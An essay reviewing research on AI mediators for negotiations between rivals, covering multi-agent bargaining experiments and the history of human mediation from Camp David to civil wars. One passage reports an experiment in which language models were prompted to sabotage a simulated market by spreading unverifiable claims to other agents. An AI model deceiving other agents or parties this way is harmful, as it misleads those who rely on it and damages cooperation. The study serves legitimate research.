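In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied how much control people are willing to give up. In groups of three, 243 participants traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Each person played one game with each of three kinds of AI help. An adviser suggested a move, which the player could change or ignore. A coach commented on the player's own plan. A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. The same model powered all three, and players could decline its help on any turn.

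When asked which they would choose for another game, 44% of participants picked the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none of them. But only groups with access to the delegate appeared to earn more than groups without AI, which had achieved 54% of the possible gains. Access to the delegate added about eight percentage points, access to the coach less than three, and access to the adviser less than one. The delegate's effect was no longer statistically significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons (p = 0.10). Because the groups without AI came from an earlier experiment, other differences between the groups may also have affected the results.

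Zhu and colleagues think people made the adviser's suggestions worse by making them more cautious, but their figures only partly support this. Accepted offers that players made with the adviser's help created almost as much value as the delegate's, 3.20 points against 3.29. The gap was larger for offers people made without help, which averaged 2.68 points in the adviser games and 3.11 in the delegate games. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegates' good offers improved trading for everyone. Time pressure may also have made the adviser less helpful, since players had 60 seconds for a proposal and spent about ten of them waiting for the AI.

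An AI mediator that can only propose has much the same role as the adviser. Officials would have more than a minute to consider its proposals, but also more reasons to change them. Gains that appear when agents bargain alone might therefore shrink once people have to approve each term.

### Mediators chosen by vote

The mediator in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has more power than an ordinary mediator because players can let it choose their move. One game in the study is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so two players who care only about their own scores both defect and get 1 point each instead of 2.

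Now add a mediator with a public rule. If both players delegate, it cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that player. Each player's points are then:

| Player's choice | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating never earns less than defecting, and it earns more if the other player delegates too. The rule needs its condition because, if the mediator cooperated for anyone who delegated, a player could defect against a delegator and take 3 points, leaving the delegator with nothing. Mutual defection remains possible even with the condition, because a player who is certain that the other will defect gains nothing by delegating.

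Tewolde and colleagues had language models design the mediators themselves. Each player proposed a rule, all of them voted for every proposal they approved of, and the most popular one took effect. The players then chose whether to delegate. The researchers compared this with repeated play, with a record of each player's past behaviour, and with contracts under which players paid each other depending on their moves. The players also proposed and voted on the contracts. Six models, all with instructions to maximize their own points, played four games in every combination. In these average scores, 0 is the result when everyone defects and 1 the result when everyone cooperates:

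| Model | No mechanism | Repeated play | Reputation | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
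| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games and lost points to the others. Contracts and mediation worked best. Some scores under contracts exceeded 1 because a player could receive payments on top of its share of the gains from cooperation. Claude scored lower partly because it was sometimes too generous.

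Mediation came second mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. GPT-4o's reasoning sometimes identified delegating as the best move, but the model then chose at random to "stay unpredictable." When the researchers simulated a population whose members gradually switched to better-performing models, scores under mediation and contracts rose to about 1. The models were also fairly good at designing mediators. In the prisoner's dilemma and a similar game about trust, 80% to 89% of the mediators they proposed made it a stable outcome for both players to delegate.

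This is the closest any of these studies comes to rivals choosing a mediator together, but their task was unusually easy. The mediator was a short rule that every player could read, and nobody had any private information. It solved the problem of distrust over what the other side would do, whereas the mediator in Hörner and colleagues' model deals with what the other side is hiding. It also needed control over the players' moves. Two states might put money in escrow on such terms, but it is hard to see how they could give a mediator control of their armies.

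*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested a voted mediator in a more complicated setting. Eighteen copies of the model DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and had to trade for the other two. A trader could cheat by taking the goods it was offered and delivering nothing in return. If both traders delegated to the mediator, neither could cheat. Over 200 rounds, Ng and Shen also added 16 programs that always cheated.

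The honest agents averaged a total of 1,556 points with the mediator and 1,209 with communication alone. Contracts, the best mechanism in *CoopEval*, did worse than communication alone, at 1,130. Here each pair had to negotiate its own contracts, and many proposals were rejected or expired unanswered, so the agents completed less than a quarter as many trades.

Ng and Shen then replaced the simple cheats with language models that tried to wreck the market. The most damaging version told agents that their trading partners were saving their best offers for others, a claim nobody could check. This reduced the honest agents' total by 13%, but the first and crudest version raised it by 14%. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of that size could be chance. Mediation's 29% lead over communication alone is larger, but that experiment also needs to be repeated.

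### What the mediator knows

Neither of these mediators had to find out what anyone wanted. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) varied how much agents knew about each other's preferences. In one of its games, two copies of the same model traded two goods, X and Y. Each agent always knew how much it valued each good. Depending on the version, it knew nothing about the other's values, knew only which good the other preferred, or knew the exact figures.

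In one of the simulated markets, agent A has two units of X and one of Y, while agent B has one of X and two of Y. A unit of X is worth 5 points to A and 55 to B. A unit of Y is worth 95 to A and 45 to B. If they swap two X for two Y, A gains 180 points and B gains 20. B can do better by offering only one Y for both X. B then gains 65 and A gains 85, so A still has reason to accept, but the total gain falls from 200 to 150. Knowing A's exact values lets B judge how much it can demand, which it could not do if it knew only that A preferred Y.

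Several strong models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, did worse when agents learned exact values instead of just preferences. GPT-6 Sol's total gains fell from 98% of the maximum to 91%. Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 72% to 86% because the extra detail helped it find better trades.

In a second game, a buyer and a seller haggled over one price. With up to four messages, exact information raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93%, but the deals became very lopsided. On a scale based on the Nash bargaining solution, where an even split scores 1, the average deal's score fell from 0.84 to 0.24, about what a 94–6 split would score. In an auction with three buyers and three sellers, Claude Opus 5.5's total gains fell from 95% of the maximum to 64%, as sellers asked for more and buyers offered less.

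Erdogan and colleagues then added a mediator to 30 of the X and Y markets, using four models. A third copy of the model, told to maximize total gains, made one proposal, which each agent privately accepted or rejected. When the mediator knew the agents' exact values, the results came close to the maximum. When it knew only their preferences, or nothing about their values, direct talks did better. In direct talks, the agents could learn from each other's offers and replies, while the mediator could not ask questions. Direct talks went better when the agents knew only each other's preferences than when they knew the exact values.

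The exact figures were therefore most useful when the mediator had them and could do harm when the other side did, which is an argument for confidential caucuses. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of information, because the mediator was also trying to maximize the total gains, while each agent was trying to maximize its own.

The researchers also gave the mediator each side's true values, which rivals would not do. Suppose B reported its own values and claimed that X was worth 49 to it and Y 51, instead of 55 and 45. B would then appear to lose 4 points by getting two X for two Y, so the mediator would expect it to refuse. The best proposal that seemed acceptable to both sides would give B two X for one Y. This small lie would raise B's gain from 20 to 65 and reduce the total gain by a quarter.

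Even with honest reports, B might object to the mediator's goal, because the proposal with the largest total gains gives A nine times as much as B. A mediator that scored well on total gains could look badly biased to anyone who wanted a more even division.

### A mediator that has to decide when to speak

In *PROMEDIATE*, Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested mediators in longer conversations. They took six cases from the teaching materials of Harvard's Program on Negotiation, such as a contract dispute between a drug company and a health insurer, and had Claude Sonnet 4 play the people. Both AI mediators ran on GPT-4.1. One had simple instructions. The other, a more elaborate "social" mediator, looked for misunderstandings, strong emotions, faulty reasoning and breakdowns in communication, then compared three possible responses before speaking.

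GPT-4.1 also scored how far the parties agreed at each turn. The table shows how much agreement rose between the first ten turns and the last ten, in percentage points:

| Parties' style | No mediator | Simple mediator | Social mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No assigned style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

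Liu and colleagues emphasize the last row, where the social mediator added about four points, but the same mediator took away about four points when the parties were avoiding difficult topics. Each figure is an average of only 30 conversations, so neither difference is strong evidence. Liu and colleagues think that frequent interruptions can disrupt an agreement that is already forming.

The scores also call for caution because the same model served as mediator and judge. People who compared pairs of excerpts agreed with its ranking 91% of the time, so the scores probably move in the right direction. But a cooperative tone also raises the scores, and they can rise without anyone signing a deal. GPT-4.1's ratings of intervention quality had almost no correlation (0.01) with whether agreement then rose faster. Liu and colleagues point out that a good mediator may have to bring a hidden disagreement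 into the open, which makes things look worse at first. If so, a short-term rise in agreement is a poor measure of a mediator.

### Agents with nobody to answer to

In several of these simulations, the parties were copies of one model. Copies probably accept the same arguments and compromises, so they may settle more easily than rivals using different systems. Erdogan and colleagues also paired models from different companies. Exact information still reduced total gains in the auctions for all six pairings, but its effects on trade and bargaining varied with the pairing. The models in *CoopEval* came from four companies, but even competing companies train on much of the same public text. A blind spot shared by the mediator and every party's agent is also a security problem, which a later section covers.

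The agents also receive their preferences as numbers, such as 45 points per unit of Y for Agent B. A government may have no settled view of what a border post or an inspection regime is worth, and its ministries may disagree. A simulation that supplies these values cannot test how well a mediator helps a party work them out.

Real negotiators have to defend a deal to people on their own side. A minister might refuse terms that are better than war because they look like surrender, or accept terms that the army will later ignore. *PROMEDIATE*'s competing parties had instructions to hold firm, but no voters, generals or shareholders could remove them for giving way. Researchers could simulate these groups too, but would have to guess how they would react.

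Some competitions now include people. *The GLEE Competition* (IAB Workshop, 2026) let people and AI agents compete in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion for $6,000 in prizes. ANAC already has a league where agents negotiate with people, and it plans to add one in 2027 where a person and an agent negotiate as a team. None of these contests includes a mediator.

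## The record of human mediation between adversaries

Human mediators have always dealt with negotiators who are accountable to other people. In 1981 Islamist soldiers shot Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, partly because he had made peace with Israel under American mediation. Historical cases like this are the only evidence about mediation between enemies with armies, and they are harder to interpret than experiments because nobody assigned the mediators at random.

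### Which conflicts get a mediator

Most statistics on the subject come from the International Crisis Behavior project, a database of confrontations between states. Hörner and colleagues cite its finding that mediators took part in 30% of crises from 1918 to 2001 and 46% of those from 1990 to 2001. Single states made up less than a third of the mediators. *Politics by means other than war* (Beardsley, 2006) notes that the share of mediated conflicts in other databases ranges from 20% to 62%. The shares differ partly because a database that reports 58% includes only conflicts with a significant use of force, while the crisis project also counts threats.

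The high rate of the 1990s did not last. Lundgren and Svensson (2020), in *The Surprising Decline of International Mediation in Armed Conflicts*, found that mediation became less common between 1989 and 2013 even though more mediators were available. They attribute this to the spread of Islamist armed groups and to counterterrorism policies after 2001, which put many conflicts out of mediators' reach. Svensson (2026), in *Where have all the peace agreements gone?*, reports that results have also worsened, with fewer ceasefires and peace agreements. An AI mediator would add to the supply of mediators, but a shortage of mediators did not cause the decline. An American company also could not simply offer one to a banned group, because in 2010 the US Supreme Court upheld a law that stops Americans from training such groups, even in peaceful dispute resolution.

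It might seem easy to measure whether mediation works by comparing conflicts that had a mediator with conflicts that didn't. But the two groups differ from the start. Suppose there are 200 crises, half easy and half hard. Without a mediator, 70% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones end in a settlement, and a mediator always adds ten percentage points. The comparison then depends on which crises get the 100 available mediators:

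| Crises with a mediator | Settled with a mediator | Settled without |
|---|---|---|
| 80 easy, 20 hard | 70% | 30% |
| 20 easy, 80 hard | 40% | 60% |

The same mediators look miraculous in the first row and harmful in the second.

Beardsley, using two databases of crises, found that states were more likely to accept mediation when their bargaining problems were manageable, since mediation has drawbacks that they would rather not accept without some benefit. Svensson's *Luxory of Choice*, by contrast, reports that parties to civil wars accepted mediation only in the most damaging conflicts. Some parties also agree to talks to gain time to rearm. Beardsley suspects this of several participants in the war in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 1998 to 2002, where the United Nations, the European Union and several African mediators all failed before South Africa succeeded. When he modelled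 the choice of mediation together with its outcome, he found that mediation helped, and that it worked best when well-resourced mediators used every tactic they had and neither side was stalling.

An AI mediator might attract more stalling. In ordinary mediation, an outside government learns who is being obstructive and may put pressure on them later. A program that is cheap and can't punish anyone removes that deterrent. Its success rate would also be as hard to interpret as the table above, especially if its developers picked the early disputes. Random assignment would solve this, and Svensson and Karen Brounéus have used it on a small scale, randomly choosing who took part in a dialogue programme in Ethiopia.

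### Thirteen days at Camp David

Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai peninsula since 1967. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wanted all of it back, without the Israeli settlements and airfields. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, wanted a peace treaty and no Egyptian army near the border. Sadat visited Jerusalem in November 1977, but direct talks then stalled, and US President Jimmy Carter invited both men to Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland. They arrived on 5 September 1978.

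Sadat opened with a harsh formal proposal. In private, he also gave Carter a list of concessions he was prepared to make later, the kind of information mediators hold confidential caucuses to collect. Carter brought the two leaders together on the second and third days, but they argued so bitterly that he kept them apart after that. For the next ten days he and his staff went back and forth between the cabins.

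At Camp David the Americans used a method called the single negotiating text, in which the mediator controls the only draft. In an ordinary negotiation each side brings its own draft and treats every change to it as a loss. Carter's team wrote the text, showed it to the Israelis and then to the Egyptians, asked each what was wrong with it, and revised it, going through 23 drafts. Neither side had to accept anything until the end, when each would say yes or no to the whole text, so criticizing a paragraph did not count as a concession. Carter wrote the part on Sinai himself and worked through much of the rest with one adviser from each side, Aharon Barak and Osama el-Baz.

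Collecting private criticisms and redrafting the text suited the dispute between Egypt and Israel because the two sides had different priorities. Egypt cared most about sovereignty over Sinai, while Israel cared most about how close Egypt's tanks would be. The final text returned the whole peninsula to Egypt but strictly limited the forces Egypt could keep there. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, also collects private criticisms and redrafts, but it stops after one round and its users have no veto.

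Some disputes needed more than good drafting. When Sadat prepared to leave on 15 September, Carter went to his cabin and warned him that this would damage relations between their countries and their own friendship, and Sadat stayed. Begin, who had vowed never to give up the Sinai settlements, agreed to let Israel's parliament decide, and it voted to remove them. The United States offered to help build two airfields in Israel's Negev desert to replace the ones in Sinai. The sides could not agree on Jerusalem, so they set out their positions in separate letters. When that issue nearly wrecked the talks on the final day, Carter brought Begin signed photographs for each of Begin's grandchildren, and by Carter's account this helped.

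The peace treaty took six more months and a trip by Carter to both countries. The United States accompanied it with about $4.8 billion in loans and grants, $3 billion for Israel and $1.8 billion for Egypt. Israel was giving up oilfields in Sinai, so the United States guaranteed its oil supply for 15 years. It also promised to arrange a peacekeeping force if the United Nations did not provide one. The United Nations did not, so the United States helped organize an international force, which has patrolled Sinai since 1982.

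Egypt and Israel have not fought a war since the Camp David Accords of 1978. The accords also included a plan for Palestinian self-government, which the American, Egyptian and Israeli leaders negotiated without any Palestinians and which was never carried out.

Beardsley thinks people give Carter too much credit for the peace between Egypt and Israel. The two countries had learned from five wars how destructive war was, Sadat had already taken the largest political risk by going to Jerusalem, and both governments had a lot to lose if they alienated Washington. The first two points suggest that a weaker mediator might have succeeded, but the third suggests otherwise, since few other mediators could have made failure so damaging for both sides.

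### Why enemies accept a mediator they distrust

Neither side at Camp David thought the United States was neutral. It was Israel's main supporter, and Sadat hoped to win it over. Zartman and Touval (1985), in *International Mediation*, argue that this is normal. They studied eight cases and concluded that parties accept a mediator "because of its ability to produce an attractive outcome", whether or not it is neutral.

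When the Soviet Union offered to mediate between India and Pakistan in 1966, Pakistan accepted even though Moscow had backed India. Pakistan secured a withdrawal to the pre-war lines, and Moscow improved its relations with Pakistan. In Rhodesia, the white minority government and the black nationalists each complained that the British and American mediators favoured the other side, but both took part because neither expected to win the war. Zartman and Touval, who discuss these cases, relied mainly on mediations that had succeeded, so their cases show that a partial mediator can be acceptable but not how often partiality ruins the talks.

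Parties may also accept mediation because they fear offending a powerful mediator by refusing, or expect it to guarantee the agreement. *Pain, pressure and political cover* (Beardsley, 2010) argues that leaders also want political cover. A mediator can signal that compromise is prudent or share the blame for an unpopular concession. A leader might say, for example, that the American president had insisted on it. It is less clear that voters would forgive a concession because a program had recommended it, although an endorsement from a system that their own side's experts had tested might help.

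Svensson notes that rebels have an incentive to invite mediation because it brings them international standing, and governments resist it for the same reason. Talking to software confers much less status than a summit, which could make governments more willing to talk and rebels less interested.

Algeria's mediation between the United States and Iran is a closer precedent for an AI. In November 1979 Iranian revolutionaries seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Algeria could not threaten or pay either government. It carried proposals between them, and the final terms of January 1981 took the form of declarations by Algeria, which each side accepted separately. The deal was a simple trade of the hostages for Iranian assets that the United States had frozen. But Algeria also helped carry out the exchange. Its central bank held the money in escrow until the hostages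 were out, and an Algerian aircraft flew them from Tehran. Zartman and Touval add that the Iranian government was ready to bargain only once the hostages had served its purposes at home. They say the International Committee of the Red Cross also manages with little leverage because the humanitarian issues it handles seldom touch a government's vital interests.

### Whether a biased mediator does better

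Parties that will accept a partial mediator might even be better off with one. In Kydd's model, bias makes a mediator's warnings believable. Svensson found a different advantage in civil wars. In his analysis of conflicts from 1989 to 2003, summarized in *Research on Bias in Mediation* (2013), mediators who favoured the government were particularly effective at bringing about settlements. He argues that a government fears rebels will exploit any power it gives them, and that rebels can ease that fear by accepting the government's friend as mediator. Salamanca notes in *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution* that mediators who favoured the rebels had no significant effect.

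*Who Brings Which Peace?* (Svensson, 2009) compared 124 peace agreements from 1989 to 2004 and found that those with a biased mediator were more likely to include power-sharing, security guarantees from outsiders and provisions on justice. Svensson argues that neutral mediators hurry to get a signature because they mainly want the war to stop, while biased mediators want the side they favour to be safe afterwards and can press it into major concessions.

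Svensson's findings don't establish that parties should choose a biased mediator. He counted a mediation as biased if any of the mediators was, so neutral colleagues may deserve some of the credit. He also argues that parties turn to biased mediators when they expect to make large concessions, and such parties might have reached a stronger agreement anyway. He measured what the agreements contained and relied on other research for the claim that such provisions make peace last. Some of what biased mediators obtain also comes at the expense of outsiders. Mediators who favoured governments were more likely to secure amnesties for the government side, which may help peace but lets people who abused human rights go free.

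Beber (2012) argues in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias* that biased mediators are relatively ineffective, and that the outsiders most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to volunteer. His evidence on bias is qualitative, so it does not overturn Svensson's statistics, but the statistical work as a whole is also inconclusive, partly because researchers mean different things by bias. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, for example, distinguishes absolute bias, which is a mediator's attachment to one side, from relative bias, which also accounts for its ties to the other. The United States in 1978 was strongly attached to Israel but was building close ties with Egypt, so it was more biased by the first definition than by the second.

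A biased mediator is useful mainly when it can get the side it favors to agree. Zartman (2008) explains in *Bias, Prenegotiation and Leverage in Mediation* that, in the Cyprus dispute, Turkey saw the United Nations and the European Union as friends of the Greek Cypriots and expected them to secure Greek Cypriot agreement. The two organizations could not or would not do so. In the referendums of April 2004, about two-thirds of Turkish Cypriots voted for the UN plan and three-quarters of Greek Cypriots voted against it.

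A biased AI mediator would be in a worse position than the UN was in Cyprus. It could propose terms that favoured one side, but it would have no alliance it could threaten to end, no aid to withhold and no long friendship with the leader it favoured. The research in favour of biased mediators therefore gives rivals no reason to tolerate a biased machine. The exception would be a machine known by everyone to be an instrument of a powerful state, but the parties would then really be dealing with the state. Salamanca's own model is closer to an AI mediator. Its mediator commits in advance to a known rule for passing on information, and in most of the situations he examines, the result is the same whichever side the rule favours.

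A mediator may look biased even when it is perfectly neutral. Norway, which mediated in Sri Lanka's civil war, helped the rebel Tamil Tigers build up the organization they needed for peace talks. Many in the Sinhalese majority saw this as taking sides. Svensson suggests that treating both parties identically would have risked weakening the side that was already weaker. An AI mediator would face the same complaint if it spent longer helping a poorly staffed delegation understand its options.

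### Whether the peace lasts

Researchers usually sort mediators' methods into three styles. A facilitator carries messages and information, a formulator also drafts proposals, and a manipulator adds rewards and threats. *Mediation style and crisis outcomes* (Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues, 2006) compared the three in crises from 1918 to 2001. It found that manipulation did most to produce formal agreements and end crises, while facilitation did most to reduce tension lastingly. EBA (2017), a summary of research for Sweden's Expert Group for Aid Studies, reports a similar pattern in other work, with coercion getting faster results and gentler methods getting results that seem to last longer.

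*Agreement without peace?* (Beardsley 2008) argues that a mediator's rewards and threats make peace more attractive than it would otherwise be, but the agreement stops suiting the parties as the mediator's influence fades and their demands change. Beardsley found support for this in crises from the same period, and later estimated that the benefit of mediation runs out after roughly four and a half years.

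*Sticks and carrots for peace* (Ruhe and Volg, 2021) reanalysed the evidence and found instead that crises with manipulative mediation were followed by substantially more stable peace than crises with no mediation. This advantage weakened over time and was no longer statistically significant after several years. Mediation without manipulation had no apparent connection with stability.

The two sides disagree partly because they ask different questions. Suppose that without a mediator, 20% of settlements collapse in the first year and 10% of the survivors collapse in each later year, while with a forceful mediator the figures are 5% and 12%. From the second year on, a surviving mediated settlement is more likely to collapse in any given year, which is the pattern Beardsley was looking for. Yet after five years 57% of the mediated settlements still hold, against 52% of the others, and the mediated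 share stays higher until the ninth year. A government deciding whether to accept a mediator would probably care more about the share of settlements that still hold.

In his reply, *Clarifying the mediation dilemma*, Beardsley (2021) accepted that looking at survival makes the choices clearer and that the gentler forms of mediation do less for stability than he had first found. He still maintained that almost all his original predictions had support. In *Patterns of Peacemaking*, Svensson and Lundgren (2015) had already concluded that mediation makes a settlement more likely in the short term, but that there was no evidence of a long-term benefit. The economist Rohner, reviewing the wider literature, warns that it has been hard to establish that mediation has any causal effect.

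An AI mediator has no rewards to withdraw, so it would avoid the weakness Beardsley identified. But Ruhe and Volg's result gives little reason to think that persuasion alone makes peace last longer. Camp David fits both accounts, because the United States kept its influence by sending military aid to Egypt and Israel for decades.

### What a machine could take over

Much of the work at Camp David was writing. An AI could produce a new draft minutes after hearing the objections to the last one, keep track of which sentences each side had already accepted, and work in Hebrew and Arabic at once. It could also search for trades, as the AI mediator did in Hale and Gratch's jersey dispute. This would help most when there are many parties, because nobody can easily keep the priorities of seven governments in mind. Beardsley, Quinn and Wilkenfeld (2019) found in *Mediating complex crises* that crises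 with many participants, including armed groups as well as states, are now the most likely to get a mediator.

An AI might keep secrets better than a human mediator. Sadat gave his list of concessions to the American president, whose country had its own plans for the Middle East and could have used the list against him in later dealings. An AI would have no such plans, but the government or company operating it might. Sadat also knew who had his list, while parties using an AI might not know who can see what they disclose.

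The rest of Carter's contribution depended on his being the American president. The airfields, the oil guarantee and the force in Sinai required money and an army, and his warning to Sadat worked because Egypt wanted American friendship. Zartman and Touval trace a mediator's leverage to the parties' own need for a solution, the mediator's ability to shift its support between them, and side payments. Of these, an AI has only the first. The Peace Science Digest also describes credibility leverage, which comes from information, knowledge of the conflict and a visible commitment to peace. A well-tested AI could acquire some of that credibility, but it would not have been a substitute for material help such as the airfields.

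A great power's government can also change during talks, a problem that a machine would not have. The United States, Britain and three other Western countries were mediating over Namibia when Ronald Reagan replaced Jimmy Carter in 1981. The new administration added conditions, and the talks stalled. Estimates suggest that mediated civil conflicts last up to twice as long when the mediator's leadership changes. An AI has no voters or allies of its own, but its maker can update it, sell it or change its instructions, and a new version halfway through the talks could disrupt them as much as a new president. Elections also occasionally help negotiations. The approaching handover to Reagan put pressure on the negotiators in the Iran hostage crisis, and a program that is always available would not create such a deadline.

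The two kinds of contribution could come from different sources. A jointly vetted AI might draft the text and keep each side's confidences, while one or more states promised the money and monitors. Most mediators are not single states, and many already have to get their guarantees from others. But a state asked to spend billions on an agreement will want a say in its terms, and Zartman and Touval found that mediators usually have an interest in what is agreed. The rivals would then have to decide how much influence to give the guarantor, even after spending months making sure that neither of them could influence the AI.

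## What people accept and where AI is used now

Dividing the work between a machine and the states that back an agreement would help only if the rivals were willing to deal with a machine. Most of the evidence on this comes from ordinary people with little at stake. They tend to be wary when they read about an AI that runs a discussion, but once they are talking to a machine, they tend to treat it much like a person.

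*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, recruited to match the adult population in age, gender, region and education. Each person read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a public discussion, such as summarizing contributions, checking facts or translating. In three of the descriptions, chosen at random, an AI did the task, and in the other three, people did. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in joining such a discussion.

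Respondents' interest was 0.30 points lower when an AI did the task, against an overall average of 3.95. This is a small effect, about 0.15 standard deviations, because answers varied widely. Respondents also expected a discussion with AI to be worse, by about 0.22 standard deviations. They were especially hesitant about AI that summarized arguments or combined opinions, which is most of what the Habermas Machine does. They were less hesitant about AI that checked facts, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think AI is probably less suited to that.

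People who saw few risks in AI, or who thought it could develop a personality or a sense of morals, showed little or no such reluctance. They were probably a minority. By the survey's estimates, someone with otherwise average attitudes would have to rate AI's risks about 2.3 points below average before the reluctance disappeared.

A mediation needs every party to take part, whereas a citizens' assembly can replace a reluctant member who drops out. If each party independently had an 80% chance of accepting an AI mediator, two parties would both accept 64% of the time, but seven would all accept only 21% of the time. Even modest reluctance could therefore rule out an AI mediator in conflicts with many parties, where it might be most useful.

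Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that their respondents had only read about the AI, while the people in Tessler and colleagues' experiments had used one. That difference seems to matter. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies that compared machines with people doing the same job. Participants rated machines much lower than people (by 0.71 standard deviations) on qualities such as empathy and attention to their needs when they only imagined the encounter, but there was no significant difference when they interacted in real time. The two groups of studies differed in other ways too, so experience may not explain the whole gap.

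A government has to decide whether to accept a mediator before using it, when these doubts are likely to be greatest. Joint vetting could ease these doubts as well as help with safety, because officials who had spent weeks testing a system would be judging it from experience instead of from a description.

### Whether people confide more in a machine

A mediator is of little use if the parties accept it but tell it nothing. Designers often hope that people will be franker with a machine because it will not think less of them, but the evidence is mixed. *Disclose with Care* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people opened up more to virtual interviewers than to human ones. Across nine studies, Zhou and colleagues found almost no average difference in how much people revealed about themselves (0.025 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.19 either way).

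Smaller studies suggest that most people don't much mind whether they talk to a chatbot or a person. In *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025), 44 participants expected no great difference, 14 said they would find it easier to disclose some things to a chatbot, and six preferred a person. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), five of 15 people felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody was watching or judging them, but some participants gave shallower answers because they felt no obligation to a human listener. By contrast, *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which people told a chatbot more about themselves, and found it more supportive, when they believed it was a person.

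These studies concern private matters that might be embarrassing. The buyer of the printing press hides its spring order because the seller would raise the price, not out of embarrassment. A machine that never judges anyone would not ease that fear. Some of the six people who preferred a human worried that their information would end up in the chatbot's data, which is closer to the buyer's concern.

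Casella and colleagues' bargaining game is better evidence about rivals because its players had money to lose. Weak players were more honest with the computer mediator than with a human one, but they may have been trusting its published rule rather than the machine.

Another way to encourage candour is to let people take things back. The chatbot in *Disclose with Care* looks for sensitive details after the interview, so that people can edit their answers without interrupting the conversation. A party to a mediation could similarly check the record of its caucus and delete a figure it regretted mentioning. The mediator would then have to start again from the edited record, because anything it had already read could still influence its proposal.

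People may also feel freer to mislead a machine. Zhou and colleagues found that people behaved less generously towards machines than towards humans, by 0.65 standard deviations, and showed less moral concern, including less guilt, by 0.38 standard deviations. In many such experiments, the losses fall on the machine. Lying to an AI mediator harms the other party, so people might feel more guilt than they did in those experiments, but these results can't show whether they would.

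The label also matters for AI agents that bargain. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), people who faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI offered the "human" 3.33 points on average and the "AI" 2.39. AI players made a similar distinction, offering 3.23 and 2.58. The gap showed little sign of closing over ten rounds. This is a bigger problem for AI delegates like Forethought's than for a mediator, which takes no share.

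### Why the source of an offer matters

An AI mediator could also help by suggesting terms that neither side would accept from the other. In 1988 the psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger proposed the idea of reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of an offer because an opponent made it. In an early experiment, researchers asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for large cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. The plan seemed even-handed or favourable to the United States to 90% of those told it came from President Ronald Reagan, 80% of those told it came from unnamed policy analysts, and 44% of those told it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

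Attributing the plan to an apparently neutral source instead of an adversary therefore recovered 36 of the 46 percentage points. Mnookin's *Why Negotiations Fail* (1993) lists reactive devaluation among four barriers to agreement and suggests how neutral third parties might help overcome each. A mediator can present one side's idea as its own, and an AI could do this routinely.

The effect also appears among people who live with the conflict. *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) tested it with real peace plans. Israeli Jews rated a plan from their own government less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In another study, Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side.

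Maoz and colleagues also found that Jewish "hawks", though not "doves", saw a proposal from a dovish Israeli government as relatively bad for their own people and good for the Palestinians. The hawks distrusted their own government as a source. A leader who defended a concession by citing an AI mediator's advice would face the same problem. The voters who most need persuading are those who distrust the government, and they would probably also distrust the experts it had sent to test the mediator.

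*Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that it can be rational to value an offer less because it comes from an enemy, since the enemy's support is evidence about what the offer is worth. Suppose a proposal is equally likely to be good or bad for one side, and its opponent supports 80% of the bad proposals but only 40% of the good ones. If the opponent supports a proposal, the chance that it is good falls from a half to a third. A neutral mediator's proposal is less suspicious, but some suspicion remains if the mediator has just met privately with the opponent.

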